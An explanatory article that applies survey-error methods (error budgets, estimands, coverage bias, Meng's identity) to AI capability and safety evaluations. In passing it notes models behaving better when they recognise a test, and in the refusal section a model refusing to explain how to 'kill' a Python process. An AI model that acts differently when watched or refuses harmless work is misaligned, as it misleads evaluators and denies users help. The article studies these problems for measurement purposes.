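# Error budgets for AI safety evaluations: applying survey methodology to capability and alignment tests

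## How survey researchers account for error, and how an AI evaluation fits

An AI evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of tasks, questions or scenarios, called items. A grader then scores each response. The grader can be an answer key, a test program, a person or a language model (called a judge). The result is usually a single figure, such as "the model passed 62% of the tasks". Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can repair faulty software. Alignment evaluations test what it tends to do, such as how often it misleads a user when that would help it finish a job.

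Suppose the 62% score comes from 400 programming tasks, and a reader takes it as a measure of how well the model programs in general. That reading could be wrong for several reasons. The 400 tasks may be easier than ordinary programming work, and a different 400 from the same collection might have given 58%. Some runs may have crashed. The instructions may have confused the model, or it may have seen the answers in its training data. The test program may have rejected correct solutions. A margin of error calculated from the number of tasks, here about ±5 points, covers only the chance variation in which 400 tasks were selected.

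Pollsters and census offices account for error with a framework called total survey error, which treats every stage of a survey, from defining the population to processing the answers, as a source of error in the final estimate. In *Total Survey Error in Practice*, Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017) warn that margins of error are too small when researchers leave out major sources, and that efforts to reduce one error can increase another. For example, pressing reluctant people to take part may bring in careless answers. An error budget applies the framework to one estimate by listing the size of each source of error and, where known, its direction.

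### The errors in a poll

A poll begins with an estimand, the exact quantity it should estimate, such as the Republican share of a state's vote. It also needs a target population (everyone the pollster wants to draw a conclusion about) and a sampling frame (the people the pollster could choose for the sample).

Coverage error arises because the frame differs from the target population. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) points out that a telephone poll misses everyone without a telephone, whichever firm conducts it. Sampling error arises because the pollster questions only some of the people in the frame. For 800 respondents, the textbook formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 percentage points. Nonresponse error arises when the people who do not answer differ from those who do. For instance, supporters of the trailing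 candidate are less likely to respond, even after pollsters adjust for demographics.

Measurement error is the gap between the recorded response and the opinion or behaviour that the pollster wanted to observe. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, gives an example from the 2008 US General Social Survey, in which 25.4% of respondents wanted more spending on "welfare" while 70.2% wanted more on "assistance to the poor". Smith cautions that if the two phrases mean different things to people, both figures may be accurate answers to different questions. Whether the 45-point gap is an error therefore depends on the estimand.

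Processing error enters after the response. In Smith's example, a clerk records a 53-year-old as 35.

### Bias, variance and what a larger sample can fix

Any of these sources can produce bias, variance or both. Bias is error that stays the same when someone repeats the survey or evaluation in the same way; variance is the spread between repetitions. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, combines them:

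$$\text{MSE} = (B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_k)^2 + \text{variance}$$

Each $B$ is the bias from one source. Lyberg (2019), in *Roots and Evolution Total Error*, includes six biases (specification, frame, measurement, nonresponse, data processing and modelling), variances for sampling, measurement, processing and modelling, and covariance terms for correlated errors. The square root of the result is the root mean square error, which is in the same units as the score.

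In an invented example, the 400 programming tasks are easier than the target population, which adds 4 points to the score, and the test program rejects some correct solutions, which subtracts 1. The net bias is 3 points. Sampling variance at a score of 62% on 400 tasks is about 5.9 squared points, so the root mean square error is √(3² + 5.9), or 3.9 points. With 40,000 tasks from the same pool, the sampling variance almost vanishes, but the error is still 3.0 points. Fixing only the test program would raise the net bias to 4 points and the total error on 400 tasks to 4.7, because the two biases had partly cancelled.

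A larger sample reduces sampling variance, but it doesn't reduce bias or every other kind of variance. If an evaluator uses one wording of the instructions for all 400 tasks, a lucky or unlucky choice shifts every score, and the evaluator can average out that effect by adding wordings but not by adding tasks. Statisticians therefore split the total variance into variance components, one for each source, such as items, prompts or judges. In Lyberg's rating of a typical survey, sampling is the only source of error with a low risk of bias.

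A larger biased sample can mislead more, because its interval narrows around the wrong value. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has derived a general formula for this problem. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates it with conversations in which users graded every response from language models. When the sample was not properly random, the average was as biased as that of a typical online opt-in poll. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

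### How the framework developed

Modern sampling theory dates from 1934, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman argued for probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Groves (2011), in *Three Eras of Survey Research*, credits Neyman with showing that such samples give unbiased estimates and measurable sampling error. Commercial pollsters were slower to adopt probability sampling and filled demographic quotas until 1948, when all the major quota polls wrongly predicted that Dewey would beat Truman.

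Neyman's theory required errors other than sampling error to be very small. According to Lyberg, statisticians doubted early on that they were, but first had to win acceptance for probability sampling. In 1944 W. Edwards Deming listed thirteen factors that affect a survey's usefulness, leaving out coverage, and warned against concentrating on only one or two. In 1946 P. C. Mahalanobis described interpenetrating samples, in which different interviewers get separate random subsamples so that differences between the results reveal the interviewers' effect. By 1961 Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad at the US Census Bureau had a model that treated sampling and response errors together.

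A cooperative public probably helped. Response rates in those decades often exceeded 90%, and Groves recalls the objection to calculating them at all: "What would you do with the number after you have it?" Participation fell from about 1990, and mobile phones made the old telephone sampling frames less reliable.

In their 2010 review, *Total survey error*, Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg called the total survey error framework the central organizing structure of survey methodology. They admitted that estimating many of its components requires burdensome study designs which "in practice most surveys do not implement". They also called the lack of routine measurement "the great disappointment" of the total survey error perspective (quoted in Meyer and Mittag, 2019, *An Empirical Total Survey Error Decomposition Using Data Combination*). They saw the framework's lasting value in planning, where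 it helps researchers balance costs against several errors.

Part of the obstacle is that measuring bias requires knowing the true values. Meyer and Mittag took these from government payment records, linking the records of two welfare programmes in New York State to three large household surveys. The surveys' total error ranged from 4% to 60% of the dollars paid. Measurement error was always the largest part, mainly because people underreported what they had received; without it, the total would have been under 10% in every survey. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to eighteen income and benefit variables in the survey behind official US poverty statistics, and found that bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of them. The main source was again respondents who did not report a payment, but survey researchers, who had no error budget,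 had long worried more about people who do not respond and had put much of their effort into that smaller error.

### What 4,221 election polls showed

Election results also give researchers a true value against which to check many polls at once. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues collected 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They compared each poll's Republican share of two-party support with the result and found a root mean square error of about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied.

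| Office | Polls (elections) | Root mean square error | Expected from simple random sampling | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average absolute bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 (241) | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 1,079 (188) | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President | 1,496 (179) | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

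To separate bias from variance they fitted a statistical model to the polls for each office:

$$y_i \sim N(p_i, \sigma_i^2), \quad \text{logit}(p_i) = \text{logit}(v_r) + \alpha_r + \beta_r t_i, \quad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i} + \tau_r^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of poll $i$ and $v_r$ is the true result of election $r$. $\alpha_r$ is a bias common to all polls of that election, and $\beta_r t_i$ lets that bias change over time. (The logit transformation keeps shares between 0 and 1.) The variance has a textbook part, which falls as the number of respondents $n_i$ rises, and an excess part, $\tau_r^2$, which does not depend on $n_i$. The average absolute bias was about 2 points. When the researchers ran the model on simulated polls with no bias, it estimated a bias of 0.2 points, so the finding is not an artefact of the method.

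Across all the elections, the errors centred near zero, so the polls did not consistently favour either party. Within each election, however, the polls tended to miss in the same direction. The researchers suggest this happens because pollsters reach similar people, use similar rules to guess who will vote and make similar corrections for nonresponse. Averaging many polls does not reduce a bias they all share. Shared bias does less harm to comparisons over time, because a constant bias cancels when one poll's result is subtracted from another's. It also cancels when two AI models are compared on the same test, provided that it affects both scores equally, which it would not if only one model had been exposed to the answers.

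The factor of two has since become a popular rule of thumb. In January 2026 a reader of the blog post *Survey Statistics* objected that bias does not usually scale with sample size, and that small, careful random samples often have less total error than huge opt-in ones. Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the polling study, agreed that treating the factor as a general rule "is problematic". With a bias of 2 points, total error is about 1.5 times sampling error for a simple random sample of 800 people, and about eleven times for one of 80,000. An evaluator therefore has no reason to expect that doubling the printed margin will give the correct total error.

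### From polls to evaluations

The tasks in an evaluation correspond to the respondents in a poll, not to its questions. An evaluation samples many tasks to test one model, much as a poll samples many people to answer the same few questions, so the number of tasks sets the sampling error. Running the model five times on one task is like interviewing one person five times. It gives a steadier result for that task but doesn't increase the sample size. The questionnaire and interviewer correspond to the measuring instrument, which in an evaluation consists of the prompt wrapper (the instructions and answer format around each task) and the grader. Many tests also use a scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and working loop.

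In an AI evaluation, the target population is all the tasks or situations the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, and the sampling frame is the task pool.

| Stage of the evaluation | Counterpart in a survey | Error that enters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the estimand and target population | Defining the concept and the population | Specification error: the quantity measured is not the one wanted | A score on short coding puzzles stands in for skill at software engineering |
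| Assembling the task pool | Building the sampling frame | Coverage error | The pool holds only tasks that a program can check |
| Choosing items from the pool | Drawing the sample | Sampling error | The 400 chosen tasks happen to be easy ones |
| Running the model | Interviewing | Measurement error | A model behaves better because it recognises a test |
| Losing runs | Failing to reach people, refusals | Nonresponse error | Long, hard tasks time out more often than short ones |
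| Extracting and grading answers | Coding and data entry | Processing error | A judge accepts a fluent wrong answer |
| Excluding, weighting and combining scores | Editing and weighting | Processing error | An average gives a large group of near-identical tasks too much weight |

Evaluators have some advantages over pollsters. They don't lose part of their sample to nonresponse, because tasks can't refuse to take part. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* notes that evaluators choose which tasks to run and grade, so they can draw a probability sample, although in practice they often score a curated subset. They can also use some extra computing time to repeat the whole test with other prompts and judges, which makes many variance components far easier to estimate than in a survey of people. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,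 Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) builds on this with a framework called Total Evaluation Error. The framework covers reliability, but checking whether the judges are correct requires outside data.

Bias is harder to measure. Survey researchers can sometimes check their estimates against election results or government payment records, but evaluators have no comparable record of how often a model would deceive its users in all the situations that matter. They have to create a reference standard for one source of error at a time, for example by having experts regrade a sample of responses.

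The categories also overlap. Smith notes that every major account of total survey error since Deming's has used a different classification, and Deming conceded that the thirteen factors were "not always distinguishable". In evaluations, contamination and grader error are hard to classify. Contamination is the tested model's exposure to test items or their answers, in training or during the test. Its effect could count as coverage error, because leaked tasks no longer resemble the unseen tasks in the target population, or as measurement error, because the response reflects memory rather than the skill the evaluator wanted to observe. A grader's mistakes could count as measurement error, because the grader is part of the instrument, or as processing error, because they come after the response.

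Giving each error only one label matters more than which label it gets, because an error listed under two headings is counted twice in the sum of biases. The rule throughout is to classify an error by the stage at which it enters. A leaked answer distorts the score when the model responds to the item, so its effect is measurement error. A grader's mistake enters after the response is complete, so it is processing error.

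## Stating what the score is supposed to estimate

An error is the difference between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, called the estimand, so evaluators must define the estimand before they can estimate the errors in a score. Suppose a model scores 62% on 400 programming tasks. If the estimand is the model's success rate in that one run, the score has no sampling error. If it is the model's success rate on all tasks of the same kind, the score could easily be off by 5 points. If it is the success rate an expert could get out of the model, the score may be 10 points too low, even if the evaluator made no mistakes.

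The data can't settle which of these questions the score answers. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics textbook, states the general rule that a dataset does not determine its own estimand. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) complain that machine-learning evaluations too often compute a score without naming a target. They borrow a remedy from international guidelines for clinical trials, in which researchers define the estimand before choosing how to estimate it. Their version has four parts: the metric, the population, the method of acquiring data (including what to do about missing data) and the rule for summarising the results.

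### A form to fill in

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) includes a similar record with fields for the object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The form below puts the conditions on the same line as the system and adds the decision that the score should inform. Its entries are invented.

| Field | A claim about the benchmark | A claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
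| Model and scaffold | A named model version with a standard scaffold, one prompt and no internet access | The same version inside a company's coding assistant, with its tools and human review |
| Tasks or situations | The 400 tasks on the list | Every bug report that staff pass to the assistant |
| Outcome | The test program accepts the first attempt | A developer accepts the fix and nobody reverses it within 30 days |
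| Period | The week of the test | The next six months |
| Decision | Which of two models to study further | Whether to buy the assistant |

The scaffold belongs in the first line because its search strategy, tools and error recovery contribute substantially to the result. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) therefore treats the combination of model and scaffold as the thing tested. The second line needs more than a label such as "legal tasks". Reynolds asks for a rule for deciding whether a given case belongs to the population.

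The outcome line has to state how many attempts count. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts at every task, then given 392 attempts per task, it will succeed at least once on about 98% of the tasks, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. If it instead succeeds on 2% of attempts at half the tasks and never on the others, its single-attempt rate is still 1%, but its best-of-392 rate is only about 50%. An evaluator can't convert one rate into the other without knowing the success rate for each task. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published safety comparisons that mixed such rates. They liken the mistake to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

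The timing of when the evaluator fills in the form also matters. Suppose someone drops 50 faulty tasks from the 400. The reasoning in *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) implies that the effect depends on how the evaluator had defined the population. If the population was a wider set of tasks, fixed in advance, dropping the 50 changes the estimate and perhaps its bias. If it was the list itself, dropping them changes the estimand, so the old and new scores estimate different quantities.

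### Four estimands for one dataset

People commonly ask the same set of results to serve four purposes, each with its own estimand.

| Estimand | Does the choice of tasks cause error? | What does the choice of prompt do? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the fixed benchmark | No, because the listed tasks are the whole population | Nothing, if the form names one prompt; adds noise, if it asks for an average over prompts |
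| Accuracy over similar items | Yes, sampling error | The same as for the fixed benchmark |
| Rate of a behaviour in deployment | Yes, sampling error and usually coverage error | Adds bias, if real users write differently |
| The most a skilled user could get from the model | Yes, if the claim extends beyond the listed tasks | A weak prompt lowers the score |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated the first two in a February 2026 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection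 of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

The plain average of the question scores can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy because they account for the selection of the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of their number, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. A statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

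The estimand also affects how an evaluator should use extra computing time. A group of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). Compared with the fallacy results, the penguin results were more consistent when a model answered the same question repeatedly but varied more from one question to another. Rerunning the same questions would therefore improve the estimate of benchmark accuracy more on the fallacy task, while adding new questions would improve the estimate of generalized accuracy more on the penguin task.

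Generalized accuracy depends heavily on what counts as "similar". Nobody has a list of all the questions similar to those in GPQA-Diamond, so the interval is right only if the actual questions behave like a random draw from that hypothetical set. Questions that seem similar to a human author may also differ for a model. NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

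An evaluator estimating a rate in deployment has to decide whose use to include. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish outputs under typical use, which matter to someone asking what an ordinary user will encounter, from outputs under adversarial use, which matter more to someone building safeguards. Before release, there is no typical use to sample. Logs from an older system are a poor substitute because users' messages depend on that system's previous answers. Simulated users also need to be validated.

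Adding a second study may not close the gap between a benchmark and deployment. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a legal research application. A fifth of the finished memos could still omit a controlling court decision, because neither study measured omissions.

The fourth estimand needs a limit on the skilled user's time, money and tools. Otherwise it has no fixed value, since another week's work might raise the score again.

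### When prompt variation is noise and when it is bias

Models often score differently when an evaluator rewords the instructions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) takes as its target the average over many prompt configurations, each of which pairs one wording with one order of the answer options. Write $a(c)$ for the success rate under configuration $c$, $\bar{a}$ for the average over all configurations in a stated set $C$, and $a^*$ for the highest rate in that set. Then:

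$$a(c) - \bar{a} \ \text{ averages zero over } C, \qquad a(c) - a^* \le 0 \ \text{ for every } c$$

Testing more prompts reduces the error when the score is supposed to estimate a model's average performance across prompts, because a randomly chosen prompt adds noise just as a randomly chosen task does. If the score is supposed to estimate the model's maximum performance, every prompt but the best gives a score that is too low, and averaging across prompts gives a worse estimate than using a single good prompt.

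Suppose a model's true success rates with five prompts are 50%, 56%, 60%, 62% and 72%. An evaluator who uses the 62% prompt gets a score 2 points above the average and 10 below the best. Averaging all five prompts gives 60%, which removes the 2-point error but widens the shortfall from 10 points to 12. A company buying a coding assistant for its staff probably wants the 60% average. A government office judging whether a model could help an expert do something dangerous needs at least the 72% from the best prompt.

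In a real test, the highest of five scores is likely to be inflated by luck, so the evaluator should rerun the prompt that produced it on fresh tasks. The new score is still a lower bound on what a skilled user could achieve, because an untried prompt or scaffold might do better. Later sections cover elicitation, the methods for finding stronger prompts and scaffolds.

### Specification error

An evaluator can choose the right tasks and prompts and still measure the wrong thing. Specification error is the gap between the concept in a claim and the quantity behind the score. To locate it, Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from the social sciences with four levels:

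- The background concept is the broad range of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe.
- The instrument is the set of procedures that apply the definition, such as annotation guidelines, a judge or a scoring rule.
- The measurement is the resulting number.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every view of what demeans people. A systematised version names some groups and lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. The instrument might be trained annotators who count those patterns, and their count is the measurement. If the list omits common slurs, the error is in the definition and more careful annotators won't fix it, whereas if the annotators overlook a listed pattern, the error is in the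 instrument. Wallach and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves readers to guess at the definition.

Refusal rate is a common stand-in for harm. The background concept is the harm that people could do with a model's help, but Chouldechova and colleagues observe that in most studies of forbidden requests, safety means refusing. A refusal may not prevent any harm. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) records a Llama-2 model declining to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. If a test counts only refusals, this behaviour raises the score, so Truong and Koyejo recommend including harmless requests to catch it. The opposite mistake is to count compliance as harm when the model's answer to a harmful request is no use to anyone.

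Refusal may not be a single tendency. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 language models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They fitted statistical models to part of the results and used them to predict the rest. A statistical model with three underlying tendencies, for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, predicted better than any with a single tendency (a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322, where lower is better). The researchers suggest that the copyright items mostly reflect what a language model memorised in training, not whether it declines harmful requests. After they removed those items, two tendencies still predicted slightly better than one. Two language-model judges produced all the scores, so some of this structure may come from the judges.

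### Whether "safety" has a true value

An error budget assumes a true value from which a score can err, and "safety" may not have one. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides good evidence for this doubt. The study took five benchmarks whose harm categories all derive from AI providers' usage policies, collected responses from 13 open models, and scored the same responses by each benchmark's procedure. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. No answer key exists to show which figure is right. Capability scores have a milder form of this problem. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that nobody can infer a capability from a score without first assuming some account of what that capability consists of.

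The usual reply is that an operational definition creates a true value. Chouldechova and colleagues separate an ideal criterion for what counts as a bad response from the judge that approximates it. If the criterion is the verdict of experts applying a developer's written policy, the true value is the share of responses in a stated population that those experts would mark as violations. An evaluator can estimate this share by paying the experts to rate a random sample, and any consistent difference between their verdicts and the judge's is a measurable bias.

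On this view, much of the spread from 97% to 12% may not be error. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer checks whether a response gives some level of answer, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which gave the 12% figure, checks whether it contains specific harmful details. Both figures could be accurate, as with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" in the General Social Survey. But the scorers also use different judge models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not separate the effect of the judge from that of the definition, so we can't tell from their data how much of the spread is error.

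Under this reply, the error budget covers the distance from the score to the definition, but not the distance from the definition to whatever people meant by safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus". That quantity has an exact true value and can be measured with almost no error, but it is worthless. Two developers with different policies also have different true values, so their scores are no longer directly comparable. Some measurement theorists would reject the reply outright, because a definition alone can't guarantee that an attribute exists or that differences in it cause differences in the scores. Stewart and colleagues work from a theory by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues that requires both for a test to measure an attribute.

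Evaluators can still check whether a claim holds under a different definition. Khan and Hadfield-Menell reasoned that if several benchmarks measure the same harm, their rankings of the models for that harm should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for different harms. Only four of the ten harm categories passed this test, all by small margins. For fraud, the average correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within a benchmark. For privacy, it was 0.29 between benchmarks and 0.69 within a benchmark, so a claim that one model protects privacy better than another may hold only on the benchmark used to make it.

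The error budget therefore includes a line for specification error, but usually as a range rather than a single figure. The evaluator can state the definition used and report the scores under reasonable alternatives. For the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the scores would range from 12% to 45%, excluding the benchmark's own scorer, which marks almost any answer as unsafe.

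## Checking whether the task pool represents the target

Once the target population is on paper, an evaluator can estimate the coverage error by comparing the task pool with it. Take a company that wants to know how well a coding assistant would handle its staff's bug reports, but has only 400 public programming tasks to test it on. The check has four steps:

1. Describe the target population by features that probably affect success, such as the type of task, its length and the background knowledge it requires.
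2. Describe the pool by the same features.
3. List the kinds of task that the pool lacks, and those that take up more of the pool than of the target.
4. Estimate how far each difference moves the score, or at least work out the largest effect it could have.

### Estimating the bias

For tasks missing from the pool, the fourth step has an exact formula:

$$\text{coverage bias} = \text{share missing} \times (\text{mean of covered tasks} - \text{mean of missing tasks})$$

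Suppose the pool represents 60% of the target tasks, and the model succeeds on 80% of those but would succeed on 50% of the rest. The score is 80%, but the true rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, so the bias is 0.4 × (80 − 50) = 12 percentage points. If the model did equally well on the missing tasks, the score would have no bias, no matter how many were missing.

Evaluators usually don't know the success rate on the missing tasks, but it has to be between 0% and 100%, so the true rate in this example must be between 48% and 88%. If a small trial on tasks of the missing kinds suggested a success rate between 40% and 70%, the range for the true rate would narrow to 64–76%, and the bias would be between 4 and 16 percentage points.

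A pool can also contain every kind of task but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the company's 400 tasks consist of 320 short bug fixes, on which the assistant succeeds 85% of the time, and 80 changes across several files, on which it succeeds 50% of the time. The assistant scores 78% overall. If the staff's reports divide evenly between the two kinds, the true rate is 67.5% and the bias is 10.5 points.

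### How benchmark developers choose tasks

Few developers select tasks in a way that would keep this bias small. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They report that 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from whatever datasets are easily available. (Another passage of the paper treats this 27.0% as additional to the 12.3% that used only convenience sampling, which would bring the total to 39.3%.) Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. A larger share, 55.2%, relied at least in part on defining a task space and picking items from it strategically. That can produce a broad pool, but nobody can calculate how likely any given task was to be included.

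Reused material also reflects the purpose it was first made for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's AIME score would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

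Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 searched for new examples of partly understood risks, and two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 34% of the benchmarks stated which risks they covered.

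A failure rate on harmful prompts also doesn't account for how often people send such prompts. When Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of real-world prevalence, systems with similar scores differed by an order of magnitude in implied deployment risk. For example, suppose two assistants each comply with 5% of harmful requests. If one in 1,000 requests to the first assistant is harmful, it gives 5 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. If one in 100 requests to the second is harmful, it gives 50.

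### Why a larger sample may not help

Coverage error is one case of a wider problem, in which the chance of getting into a sample depends on the outcome. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for the error of any sample average:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. $\rho$ is the correlation, across the population, between a member's outcome and whether that member is in the sample. If members with high outcomes are more likely to be in the sample, $\rho$ is positive and the sample average is too high. The identity assumes that outcomes are recorded accurately, so it leaves out measurement and processing error.

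Meng's identity and the coverage formula are the same equation in different terms when "in the sample" means "in the pool". In the example with the 12-point bias, $f$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is about 0.47 and $\rho$ is about 0.31. The coverage formula is easier to use when the evaluator can name what is missing, but Meng's identity shows more clearly how much bias a small $\rho$ can cause in a large dataset.

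Meng applies the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, report how they intend to vote. Half of all voters support Donald Trump, but only 0.95% of his supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump's share among the respondents is then 47.5%, 2.5 points too low. The correlation between responding and supporting Trump is only −0.005, close to what Meng estimated from a large online survey of that election. But the second term of the identity is √99, or nearly 10, and −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 comes to −0.025. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so by mean squared error the 2.3 million responses are no more accurate than that sample. The textbook margin of error for 2.3 million responses would be less than a tenth of a point.

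An evaluator can't estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people outside it. Meng could calculate it only because the election revealed the true result. Random selection avoids the problem by making the correlation zero on average, with a typical size of about one divided by the square root of the population size. For US voters, that is roughly 0.00007.

The simulation mentioned earlier from *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* reproduces this effect with language models. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They also chose which response to continue each conversation from, and rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was only 0.54 times as likely to appear as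 a rejected one, much as a company's reviewers might look mostly at conversations that went badly. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of only about 0.03, but the selection rates still imply a sample average almost 4 points too low.

Larger samples had the same bias because they under-represented the chosen responses to the same degree. Prediction-powered inference, which combines a judge's scores for every response with human ratings for a sample, does not remove the bias either, because it corrects the judge's scores using human ratings from the same skewed sample. The judge scored the chosen responses only about 5 points higher than the others, while participants rated them about 28 points higher. An evaluator with a record of which responses people chose could have corrected the average by weighting. Without that record, the evaluator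 could not have detected the bias from the sampled ratings.

### Two pools meant to represent real work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built one of the most widely cited capability measures, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR's fitted curve gives a model an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes a pool made up mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) put the pool at about 230 tasks from about 80 families. Each task is self-contained and well specified, with a clear success criterion that a program can check.

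That description leaves out much of what professionals do. Most jobs involve other people, draw on earlier conversations or familiarity with an existing codebase, and produce results that no program can score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours, since an experienced colleague would already know the project.

There is some evidence that models do worse on the work missing from the task pool. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR graded their work holistically instead of by program. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits, adds that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Anyone who treats the published horizon as a measure of office work in general is therefore likely to overestimate the models, possibly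 by a large factor.

For software work alone, the direction of the bias is harder to determine. The same note explains that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. This links selection to the outcome, as in Meng's identity, and probably makes the pool harder than ordinary software work of the same length. Automatic grading has the opposite effect. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so models may be unusually good at such tasks.

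METR has since widened the pool. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These early measurements of the second mean in the coverage formula suggest that the gap between checkable work and work requiring judgement is still wide.

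OpenAI's GDPval consists of economically valuable tasks from different occupations, and expert graders judge the results. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared it with 42 other benchmarks for AI agents. They used a language model to match each benchmark's tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and work activities, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. GDPval's 220 tasks touched 47.8% of work domains and 58.5% of skills, and no other benchmark touched more of either. SWE-bench, a well-known software benchmark ten times its size, touched 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of skills.

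GDPval still misses more than half of the domains. Some of them consist mostly of physical labour, which a test of digital work can't include. The percentages also count a domain as covered if even one task falls within it, so they are not the "share missing" in the coverage formula. To calculate that share, an evaluator would need to know each domain's share of the target, such as its share of jobs or of requests to an assistant, and judge whether a few tasks can represent a whole domain.

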